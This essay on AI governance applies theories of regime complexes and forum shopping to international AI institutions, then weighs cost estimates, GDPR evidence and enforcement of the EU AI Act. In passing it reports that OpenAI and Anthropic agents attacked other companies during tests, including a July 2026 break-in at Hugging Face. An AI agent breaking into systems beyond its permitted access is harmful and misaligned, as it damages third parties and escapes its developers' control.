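When powerful actors disagree, each can take its case to a different organisation. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Kal Raustiala and David Victor called the resulting arrangement a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions on one issue, none of which ranks above the others. These have since become so common that *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Raustiala, 2018) presented them as the signature feature of international cooperation in this century.

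Raustiala and Victor observed that when governments negotiate on a new issue, older agreements usually cover parts of it already. Each government takes its demands to the institution whose members and mandate favour its position, a practice known as forum shopping. The institutions then produce conflicting rules. None of them can overrule the others, so governments often leave the conflict unresolved and work out what the rules mean later, as they implement them.

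Political scientists have studied how governments chose between forums when making rules on plant genes. Into the early 1980s, governments largely treated seeds and wild plants as a common heritage that anyone could use. Richer countries, whose companies were breeding and engineering new varieties, then obtained stronger intellectual property rules through trade negotiations. Developing countries, where much of the wild material grows, secured recognition of their sovereignty over it in the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. Each side got rules it wanted from a different forum, and the two sets of rules did not fit together well.

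Marc Busch refined the idea in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (2007). He argued that a government considers both its chance of winning a dispute and where the precedent will help or hurt it later. The United States took a complaint about Canada's protection of its magazines to the WTO, where a win could also help it against other countries that protect their culture. Mexico took a complaint about American tariffs on brooms to a panel under the North American trade agreement, so the ruling had less effect on its trade with the rest of the world. A government that fears the precedent may also not file at all.

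### A map of the AI regime complex

Forum shopping requires several forums with overlapping tasks, and AI has many. *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg, 2025) maps them, coding more than a hundred institutions. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, describe it as the first systematic analysis of its kind. Its approach builds on Geith's conference paper *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, which described regime complexes along four dimensions (scale, diversity, density and hierarchy) and used a new dataset of international AI institutions to trace the AI regime complex's development from 2015 to 2024.

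Guey and colleagues report that the field has no hierarchy, is concentrated in Europe and is only weakly differentiated by function. Without a hierarchy, no institution can settle a conflict between, say, OECD principles and a UN resolution. The institutions also do not clearly divide tasks such as setting standards, inspecting and settling disputes, so a government unhappy with one forum can expect to find another doing something similar. The concentration in Europe suggests that governments elsewhere may have more reason to look for alternatives.

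The study is limited evidence about power. Guey and colleagues point out that it maps how institutions relate to one another but not what they value, and that its coverage ends before the newest bodies appeared. Counting institutions also does little to show which ones can make a company change its behaviour.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) raises a more basic objection, accepting that commercial AI has a regime complex but arguing that strategic AI does not. On this view, American chip controls and China's drive for self-sufficiency belong to opposed security systems with incompatible aims, rather than being overlapping attempts to govern a shared problem. The objection is persuasive for chips, because China has no forum in which it could realistically get the American controls overturned. It is less persuasive for models, because the same model can be a commercial product under the EU's AI Act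 and a security concern in Washington. Governments can therefore choose whether to assign it to consumer regulators or defence ministries.

For frontier AI, the theory predicts that governments that want rules based on human rights will prefer the Council of Europe, while those that want to emphasise development and sovereignty will prefer open UN bodies. Busch's version adds that a government may avoid a forum where it would win. The United States, for example, might keep a dispute about access to AI models out of the WTO, even with a strong case, for fear that others would use the ruling against its own export controls. However, AI forums mostly produce declarations, which set weaker precedents than trade panel rulings.

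This explanation would be less convincing if governments kept taking proposals to forums where they expected to lose, even when better ones were open to them. It would also fail if the choice of forum made no difference to the content of the rules. Forum shopping need not end in stalemate. According to the University of Jena's *New Publication in the European Journal of International Relations*, Kreuder-Sonnen, Schmotz and Zürn analysed 77 conflicts between the norms and rules of overlapping institutions, and their model allows such conflicts to end in either deeper integration or further fragmentation.

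### Dissatisfied governments build a rival

*Contested Multilateralism* (2014), by Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, examines what happens when a coalition of governments, sometimes joined by private groups or international officials, dislikes an established institution's rules or practices and cannot get the changes it wants from within. If the coalition has a credible alternative outside the institution, it can move the issue to another existing body or set up a new one to challenge the old. Morse and Keohane called the second option competitive regime creation.

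One of their cases is the Proliferation Security Initiative. In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. The United States let it go because there was no basis in international law for seizing the cargo. The following year the United States and ten partners launched the initiative, which has no treaty or secretariat and whose members help one another intercept such shipments. The case shows that the dissatisfied party can be the strongest state in the world.

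The most obvious candidate in AI is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 and which Guey and colleagues interpret as competitive regime creation. To identify what it might rival, they coded fifteen AI institutions and instruments by how they admit members, how developed their organisation is and what they emphasise. They measured emphasis by adding up each text's emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. The bodies that screen members for shared values were the ones that leaned towards rights and safety. Governments outside these bodies could therefore object to their membership rules, their aims or both.

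One team assigned the scores from public documents and didn't formally test whether other coders would agree. Guey and colleagues also weaken their own interpretation by concluding that the Chinese proposal is best understood as a way for developing countries to coordinate. A body that mainly prepares common positions for UN meetings doesn't challenge anyone's rules. Morse and Keohane's theory would explain such a body only if its members used it to contest what an existing institution does. The theory has a similar problem with the US-led Pax Silica, unless someone can name the institution whose rules its members set out to escape.

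The theory predicts that governments will create new AI bodies after trying and failing to reform an old one. If most founders were content with the existing institutions, or never tried to change them, they must have had some other motive.

### Powerful states keep their options open

Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs thought the disorder itself served a purpose. In *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), they described four strategies by which powerful states keep international law fragmented:

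- They prefer many narrow agreements to a few broad ones.
- They negotiate at one-off or infrequent meetings.
- They avoid creating officials or judges with independent authority.
- They move to another venue when weaker states gain influence in the current one.

Weaker states do best in broad, permanent organisations, where they can trade votes across issues and build lasting coalitions. Separate agreements break up those coalitions, and only rich countries can afford enough diplomats and lawyers to follow every negotiation. An agreement without a court or a secretariat is also easier to reinterpret or abandon.

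Richer countries, for example, were frustrated that developing countries had resisted stronger protection in the UN's intellectual property agency, so they moved the subject into the trade talks that created the WTO. When developing countries began to use the WTO to defend access to medicines, the United States sought stricter terms in bilateral trade deals.

Much of frontier AI governance looks the way Benvenisti and Downs would expect. The AI summits meet occasionally, with a different host each time, and the US–China dialogue has no independent staff. In a related argument about AI, Floridi's *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* argues that the actors best placed to consolidate the field have the least reason to do so, which makes fragmentation stable. Companies and states that want little regulation also gain, in his view, because they face a variety of frameworks instead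 of one coherent set of demands.

But powerful states may not have caused the fragmentation that suits them. Britain, a middle-sized power, started the AI summits, and South Korea, France and India hosted later ones. Functions are also only weakly differentiated, whereas the first strategy should produce narrow agreements with distinct tasks. Supporting the theory would require evidence that Washington or Beijing had turned down a broader or more permanent arrangement because weaker states would have gained influence in it.

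A standing AI agency that had its own inspectors, was hard to leave, and was backed by the United States or China would count against Benvenisti and Downs's theory. Nuclear energy is a partial precedent. Floridi notes that fragmented nuclear arrangements eventually consolidated around the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union supported both. Benvenisti and Downs could reply that the treaty imposed far greater obligations on countries without nuclear weapons than on those with them. An AI agency would therefore be a clearer counterexample if its inspectors could enter American and Chinese data centres too.

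### Use, select, change, create

All six explanations are mainly about who wants which channel, and most explain less about the order in which governments try them. Joseph Jupille, Walter Mattli and Duncan Snidal proposed in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013) that governments first use the institution that already deals with an issue. If the results are bad enough, they select a different existing institution. If none is suitable, they try to change one, and they create a new one only as a last resort.

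The reasoning is that officials have limited time and information, so they stay with a familiar institution until it performs unacceptably rather than compare every possible one. They then consider the next option, which is usually more expensive and less predictable. A new organisation needs money, staff and voting rules, and its founders cannot be sure how it will behave.

The early history of AI governance partly fits. Schmitt's *Mapping global AI governance* sorted initiatives by who led them and whether they worked within existing international architecture, and found that governments tended to handle AI within existing frameworks. The OECD's 2019 AI principles are an example of the first step. The UN's scientific panel is closer to the third, since member states added a new body to an old organisation.

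Other events came too early to fit a strict sequence. A group of mostly advanced economies launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, only a year after the OECD principles, and Britain convened the first AI safety summit in 2023 without first trying to reform every existing forum. These cases fit the reasoning behind the sequence better, because a summit or a loose partnership takes much less effort to set up than a treaty organisation and may be easier to create than an old institution is to change. The sequence should therefore hold best for bodies with real authority. If governments founded an inspection agency for frontier AI without first trying to give the job to an existing organisation, that would be strong evidence against the sequence.

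### Explaining a choice does not justify it

None of these theories shows that a government chose well. Putnam makes this point about the Bonn deal. He was explaining how it became politically possible, and economists still argued about whether it had been wise. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) likewise distinguishes, for AI research, the empirical task of explaining global governance from the normative task of judging it.

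A policy's merits are separate from the motives behind it, so a selfish motive does not prove that a policy is bad. Companies may support federal pre-emption because they expect weaker rules, but a single federal law might still be better than fifty state laws. Likewise, fragmentation may have benefits even if powerful states like it for the reasons Benvenisti and Downs give. Cihon, Maas and Kemp, whose 2020 work Guey and colleagues summarise, found that competing forums have costs but can also experiment and adapt. Floridi, a critic of the present arrangements, agrees that a regime complex is not harmful in itself.

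The opposite mistake is to assume that governments will build an institution because the world needs it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argues that the goals of AI governance, including collective security against destabilising uses, will require a regime complex of several institutions with different members. That may be right as a recommendation, but a prediction would also have to show which governments have both a reason to build those institutions and enough support at home to join them.

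## What do the EU's AI rules cost, and what is the evidence?

A government that regulates through the EU cannot change the law alone, so it has good reason to ask what the law costs. Estimates for the AI Act range from a few hundred thousand euros for one small company to €31 billion for the European economy. Nearly all concern businesses that sell AI for uses such as hiring, lending or medicine. The Act regulates developers of frontier models in a separate chapter, with different duties and an earlier start date, and the best-known estimates exclude that chapter.

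### What the Act requires of frontier developers

The Act places its heaviest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its legal category for the most capable models. A model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes this when training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, a threshold the Commission can change as algorithms and chips improve. The Commission can also designate a smaller model after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

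Every provider of a general-purpose model, large or small, has some basic duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page lists. It must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers need not do the documentation unless their model carries systemic risk. For models that do, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out four more duties:

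- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use.
- Track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

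A Code of Practice spells out these broad duties in more detail. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), thirteen independent experts drafted the code. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of the most advanced models. For example, where the duties call for reports "without undue delay", the safety and security chapter sets deadlines that vary with the harm, such as five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

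Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties apply either way. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. Signing gives a developer more legal certainty, and the Commission must take the developer's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral among the signatories, but not Alibaba or DeepSeek. Meta declined to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers severe risks. In a statement carried by Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*, the company called other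 parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists the grounds for a fine, which include breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, supplying misleading information and refusing access to a model. For any provider with turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million rather than 3 per cent of turnover. The provider has a right to be heard before being fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

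So far the European Commission has moved gradually. In a note on its AI Act help site, it called "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice and said it might use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training content and had stayed out of the informal dialogues.

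By October the Commission had confirmed that it had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that both had admitted their software attacked other companies during tests. The Commission has few people for this work. Stan (2026) counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

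Nobody has published a reliable total for what these duties cost developers, but paperwork is probably a small part of it. Stanford's AI Index estimated the computing cost of training GPT-4, a 2023 model just above the EU threshold, at about $78 million. A company that can spend this much can afford a compliance team, and most leading developers already publish safety frameworks for other reasons. Delay could cost them more. If an evaluation or a dispute with the Commission held back a leading model for two months, the developer would lose sales while its rivals caught up. That cost would depend on how the AI Office behaves, which is hard to predict from its first few months.

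### The separate duties on high-risk uses

A company that sells software to rank job applicants has different obligations. The Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including some in education, employment, credit, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and it also covers AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Suppliers of high-risk systems need good training data, human oversight, technical documentation and a quality management system (written procedures for designing, testing and correcting a product). They must also check that the product complies with the Act before selling it and monitor it afterwards.

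These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies have spent money preparing for the high-risk rules, but none has yet had to comply with them, so any figure for their full cost is a forecast.

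### The €31 billion estimate

The most quoted forecast dates from July 2021, three months after the Commission proposed the Act. Mueller presented it in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* for the Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. He predicted that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years, and would cut AI investment by almost 20 per cent.

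The calculation used figures from a study of compliance costs that the Commission had paid CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies to carry out. The researchers had estimated that a supplier with none of the required measures in place would spend an extra 17 per cent on a high-risk AI system. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected that the Center had apparently applied the 17 per cent to all AI investment, although the researchers had assumed that only 10 per cent of systems would be high-risk, within the Commission's expected range of 5 to 15 per cent. It added that many suppliers already did some of what the law required, such as checking their products' accuracy, and would pay less than the full 17 per cent.

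Mueller replied that the 10 per cent was arbitrary. He said the sectors with high-risk uses made up as much as 35 per cent of the economy, and that regulators could add uses later. CEPS answered that the Act covers specific applications. In education, for example, it treats software that grades students or decides on admissions as high-risk, but not every program a school uses.

CEPS is right about the arithmetic. If €31 billion is the cost with every system covered, multiplying that figure by the share of systems that are high-risk corrects the error. The appliedAI Institute in Munich provided another estimate of that share in 2023, when it classified 106 corporate AI systems. It found 18 per cent high-risk, 42 per cent low-risk and 40 per cent unclear. If all the unclear ones turned out to be high-risk, the share would be 58 per cent.

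| Assumed share of AI spending under high-risk duties | Basis | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15% | Commission's expected range | €1.6–4.7 billion |
| 10% | CEPS | €3.1 billion |
| 18% | appliedAI, clear cases only | €5.6 billion |
| 35% | Mueller's count of sectors | €10.9 billion |
| 58% | appliedAI, with all unclear cases | €18.0 billion |
| 100% | The Center's headline figure | €31 billion |

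Even with Mueller's own share of 35 per cent, the estimate is only about a third of his headline figure. The lower rows are also rough, because they assume that high-risk systems cost as much to build as others and ignore what suppliers already do. The 2021 evidence best supports a cost of a few billion euros over five years, but that is still a projection from a draft law.

The official figures could also be too low. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, noticed that the Commission relied on the CEPS study but left some of its cost categories out of the official assessment, including the quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), the Commission's staff said that including this cost would be misleading because most suppliers already had such a system. Makers of medical devices may have one,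 since they have worked under product-safety law for decades, but it is less clear that a start-up selling recruitment software would.

The draft also changed. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) complained in *More Than Meets The AI* that its definition of AI covered a great deal of ordinary software. Legislators later narrowed the definition, exempted systems that fall under a listed use but pose no significant risk, and added the chapter on general-purpose models, which the 2021 draft did not contain. The €31 billion figure was therefore never an estimate of the cost of regulating frontier AI, although people still cite it in arguments about the Act as a whole.

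### Fixed costs and small firms

The more serious objection is that the cost weighs most on small suppliers, because a quality management system costs roughly the same whether a company sells ten copies of a product or ten thousand. The CEPS study estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it another €71,400 a year. Mueller's figure of up to €400,000 for a small business appears to be the sum of the highest setup estimate and one year's maintenance. He calculated that this would consume about 40 per cent of the profits of a company with €10 million in turnover.

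The Commission called this a truly exceptional case. One of its officials told Tech Monitor that the estimate came from a medical devices expert, who had in mind a company of 100 employees building a quality system from scratch. Later versions of the claim put the cost higher. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article that urged legislators to delay the Act, estimated that a company of 50 people would face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 and up to €150,000 a year after that.

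Most small and medium-sized businesses will pay none of this because they do not supply high-risk systems. That was the conclusion of the Commission's own test, which Ireland's Department of Enterprise cites in its *AI Act* assessment. For a supplier with a turnover of €10 million, however, €330,000 is 3.3 per cent of a year's sales, compared with 0.03 per cent for one with €1 billion. As Mueller argued in reply to the Commission, if established companies already have quality systems and newcomers don't, the rule protects the established ones. Subsidies or shared testing facilities could offset this. The Commission told Tech Monitor that it planned support of that kind, but did not say how much of the bill it would cover.

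The argument is much weaker for frontier models. No small firm trains a model above 10²⁵ operations with its own money. A start-up that adapts someone else's model could in theory take on the duties, but under Commission guidelines from July 2025 this normally happens only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

### Delayed and withheld products

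Companies sometimes respond to EU rules by releasing products there later than elsewhere, or not at all. Google released its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and in the EU in July. Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, where they arrived the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, to European customers because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but did not release it in the EU until the end of February 2025.

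All four delays hurt Europeans, but none is good evidence about the effects of the AI Act. The Act's duties on general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, after all four decisions. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Meta's dispute was mainly about using Europeans' posts as training data, which falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Sora was also late in Britain, which has no AI Act but kept privacy rules much like the EU's when it left.

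Critics can fairly answer that developers deal with all these laws at once, and that the AI Act adds another. It is also hard to tell how much of a company's delay is necessary and how much is meant to put pressure on regulators. A useful test would compare launch dates for the same products in the EU, Britain and the United States before and after August 2025. If the EU's lag behind Britain grew, the Act would be a plausible cause, since the EU and Britain have similar privacy law.

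### Lost investment and the GDPR studies

The Center's prediction that AI investment will fall by almost 20 per cent seems to restate its estimate of compliance costs. Tech Monitor gives the lost investment as €10.9 billion, which is also the Center's figure for compliance spending in 2025. ITIF (2021) said the analysis left out deterred investment in start-ups and a possible brain drain because it could not quantify them. Those effects might matter more than compliance costs, and the best evidence on them comes from research on the GDPR.

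*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, uses a difference-in-differences design to compare changes in venture investment in the EU and the United States over the same period. If weekly deals fell from 100 to 95 in the EU while rising from 100 to 112 in the United States, this method would attribute the gap of 17 to the GDPR, on the assumption that the two would otherwise have moved in parallel. In the actual data, EU ventures closed 17.6 per cent fewer deals a week after the GDPR took effect, relative to American ones, and raised 39.6 per cent less in the average deal. The effects were strongest for young companies and those that depended on data.

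Together, these two numbers imply that total funding fell by about half compared with the United States. It seems unlikely that a privacy law caused a permanent fall of that size, and European start-ups raised record sums in 2021. Some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would act. The comparison also overstates the loss to the world if investors moved money from European companies to American ones, because the same money both lowers the European total and raises the American one.

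*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, covers 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and in the following quarters developers launched half as many new ones as before. Using a model of how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to enter the market, the researchers estimated that users' benefit from apps would be about a third lower in the long run. They reasoned that nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so when developers launch fewer, some that would have become popular never appear.

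The fall in launches is striking, but the study's design is weaker than a comparison between regions, because developers sell the same apps worldwide and there was no clean control group unaffected by the law. Other changes to the Play Store in 2018 could have contributed to the fall. A raw count also treats an app that nobody opened the same as a popular one, and the estimate of users' losses depends on the model.

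Two more studies help explain how such losses arise. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that just after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers, and the supplier market became 17 per cent more concentrated, largely to Google's benefit. The number of suppliers recovered by the end of 2018. Using records from a large cloud provider, Mert Demirer and colleagues found that two years on, EU companies stored 26 per cent less data than comparable American ones, as if the law had raised the cost of data by about 20 per cent.

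How much of this applies to the AI Act depends on the part of the Act. The GDPR covers almost any organisation that handles personal data, and it restricts the use of data that many internet companies depended on. The AI Act's high-risk rules cover a minority of systems and mostly require suppliers to test, document and monitor their products. Like the GDPR, they impose costs before the first sale, which is probably what hurt app developers, so it is reasonable to expect fewer start-ups in recruitment or medical software. The GDPR's effect on small developers has little bearing on the frontier duties, which apply to a handful of companies, all with global sales, and which Brussels enforces centrally.

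None of the figures from the Center, CEPS or The Parliament Magazine identifies a causal effect of the AI Act, and most of the law has no such effect to measure yet. Researchers could still learn from how companies prepare. For example, the Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules but left the general-purpose ones in place. If investors had been avoiding high-risk products because of the Act, funding for start-ups making them should have recovered relative to other European AI companies once the delay became likely. The effect on frontier models is harder to measure because there are few developers and the law covers all those that sell in Europe.

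### Legal uncertainty

A company can budget more easily for a known duty than for one whose scope is unclear. This problem seems to have been common for high-risk uses, since appliedAI could not classify 40 per cent of systems. It also exists for frontier models. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and some lawyers doubted that the Act covered a model not yet on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the rules do not apply during testing, but do once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. According to the site, this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

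The official's answer is sensible policy, but it is legally awkward because a developer would learn that the Act applied to its test only after the test had gone wrong. Courts can settle such questions, but that may take years. The Commission could settle some of them sooner by publishing guidance.

The Omnibus also added uncertainty. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). That was nine days before the original deadline for most high-risk uses. Companies that had waited, betting on a delay, ended up better off than those that had prepared on time and so spent the money earlier than they needed to. The companies that waited may do so again before the new deadline in December 2027.

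### Draghi's argument about competitiveness

The most influential critic of EU digital rules was Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy, who wrote *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024) at the Commission's request. He reported that developers in the United States had produced about 70 per cent of the foundational AI models since 2017, and that only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European. Nearly 30 per cent of the start-ups that were founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 and reached a value of $1 billion had moved their headquarters abroad, most of them to the United States.

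Draghi blamed regulation for part of this. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. He wrote that overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act could hold European companies back, and noted that some leading models already exceeded the Act's computing threshold. In a speech a year later, he cited the estimate that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by 20 per cent, and called for pausing the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood.

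His report does not show that the AI Act caused Europe's lag, and could not have, because the Act had entered into force only a month before he published. Most of his remedies do not concern the Act. He wanted additional investment of €750 billion to €800 billion a year, deeper capital markets, cheaper energy and fewer barriers between member states. Compliance costs of a few billion euros over five years are small compared with that investment, although a law can also discourage investment, which compliance costs do not include.

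In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, makes the fullest defence of the EU's rules. She attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to four other causes: an unfinished single market, shallow and fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws combined with a fear of failure, and a poor record of attracting talent from abroad. The timing supports her, since Google, Amazon and Facebook had become giants long before the GDPR, let alone the AI Act. So do Draghi's own figures, which show that investors raised only 5 per cent of the world's venture capital in the EU, against 52 per cent in the United States.

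Bradford is persuasive about why Europe fell behind, but her argument is less useful for predicting what one more law will do. Regulation can still harm a country held back mainly by scarce capital, and the GDPR studies point to such losses, at least in the short run. The two explanations also overlap, because Bradford would attribute to fragmentation some obstacles that a business owner would call regulation. When a start-up in Lisbon struggles to expand into Germany, for example, the obstacle is often a difference in national rules on tax, employment or insolvency.

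### One EU law or 27 national ones?

Cost estimates usually compare the Act with having no AI law. Without the Act, some member states would probably have passed their own AI laws. Italy passed one in September 2025, although the Act had already limited what the statute could contain. In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator stopped OpenAI from offering ChatGPT there for about four weeks. US states have also passed their own AI laws in the absence of a federal one.

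Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company spends €100,000 on complying with its first national AI law and €10,000 on adjusting to each further one. With 27 national laws, it would pay €360,000. An EU law would then save it money if complying cost less than 3.6 times as much as complying with a single national law. If only five member states legislated, the company would pay €140,000, so an EU law that cost 40 per cent more to comply with than a single national law would save it nothing.

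The saving from a single EU law depends on how many governments would otherwise have passed their own, and how strict those laws would have been. It is unlikely that all 27 would have legislated. Many smaller states would have waited, and existing laws on discrimination, privacy and product safety would have continued to apply. A purely domestic company also gains nothing from harmonisation and may face stricter rules than its own parliament would have chosen. The saving shrinks further if national authorities interpret the Act differently. That could happen for high-risk systems, but not for frontier models, which only the Commission supervises. The case for a single law is strong for frontier models, because few member states could staff a serious testing unit and a developer gains nothing from having several governments repeat the same evaluation.

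### Benefits that the cost studies omit

A cost of €3.1 billion over five years is about €620 million a year, or roughly €1.40 per EU resident. To justify it, the high-risk rules would have to prevent at least that much harm each year, for example from people wrongly refused jobs, loans or medical care. Nobody has estimated how much they will prevent. The Commission told Tech Monitor that the law would also give businesses legal certainty and increase public trust, which would encourage people to adopt AI. Mueller replied that there was no evidence that European AI start-ups were weak because of a lack of trust. He was right to ask for data on that point, but his report counted only costs, so readers can't tell from it whether the law is worth having.

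The benefits of regulating frontier models depend on preventing rare disasters. Suppose, for illustration, that the duties cost developers €500 million a year and that a severe AI-enabled attack would do €100 billion of damage in Europe. The duties would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of such an attack by half a percentage point. People who think the danger is remote will doubt that any rule can achieve this, while those who take the developers' own warnings seriously will think the threshold is easy to meet. A model's risks also reach people outside the EU, so counting only European damage understates the benefit.

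It is uncertain whether the duties reduce the danger by much. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed the Code of Practice when their agents attacked other companies during tests. Signing did commit them to reporting serious incidents and taking corrective measures, and the Act let the Commission back its questions with the threat of a fine. Better information helps even when it comes too late to prevent the first accident. How much the Commission can do with it will depend partly on its 36 evaluators.

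### What the Omnibus shows about the critics' influence

In July 2025 about fifty companies in the EU AI Champions Initiative asked the EU to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years, for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. The EU refused to delay the general-purpose duties, which took effect on 2 August 2025 as planned, as ActuIA's *New Milestone for the AI Act* reported. The companies got most of what they wanted on high-risk uses. The Omnibus delayed those rules by sixteen months for listed uses and twelve months for regulated products, and relaxed some requirements for certain categories of business.

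This fits the expectation that companies unable to turn to national parliaments will press Brussels to amend the law, but practical problems could also explain it. The European Commission said that consultations in 2025 had revealed problems in carrying out the Act, including that European standards bodies had missed their deadline for the technical standards suppliers would use to show compliance. Even a government with no sympathy for the critics might have hesitated to enforce rules before those standards existed.

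The critics won a delay for companies that sell AI for ordinary business uses, but the duties on the most capable models remained, with a stronger enforcer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role and added prohibitions. One bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

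The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, which is slow compared with the pace of AI development but quick for major legislation. This suggests that EU governments can correct a joint rule when enough of them agree that it needs correcting, despite the common objection that supranational law is nearly impossible to correct once made. However, the Omnibus postponed duties, which is easier than redesigning them.

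### Pressure from Washington

Compliance studies leave out another possible cost, which is retaliation by a trading partner. The US administration criticised the Commission in August 2025 for confirming the Code of Practice as a way to comply with the Act, as Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported. Most American pressure since then has concerned other digital rules:

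- **June 2026.** President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.
- **July 2026.** Members of Congress urged him to open a trade investigation into the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which governs illegal content and other risks on online platforms. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, explained that they wanted him to use Section 301, a US law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. Days later Trump said that the United States would investigate and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, as CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* reported.
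- **October 2026.** Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, warned that European companies could face "devastating" reprisals if Brussels restricted American technology firms. CursDeGuvernare's *Ambasadorul SUA avertizează UE cu privire la "represalii devastatoare"* reports that he also urged Europe to give up its regulatory mentality during a race with China in AI.
- **November 2026.** The State Department restated its opposition to an EU-wide digital services tax, according to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*.

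The dispute also extends beyond technology. Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026) reports that Washington accused Brussels in August of helping China to evade tariffs. The whole cost of these threats therefore can't be attributed to the AI Act, and repealing it would not necessarily end them.

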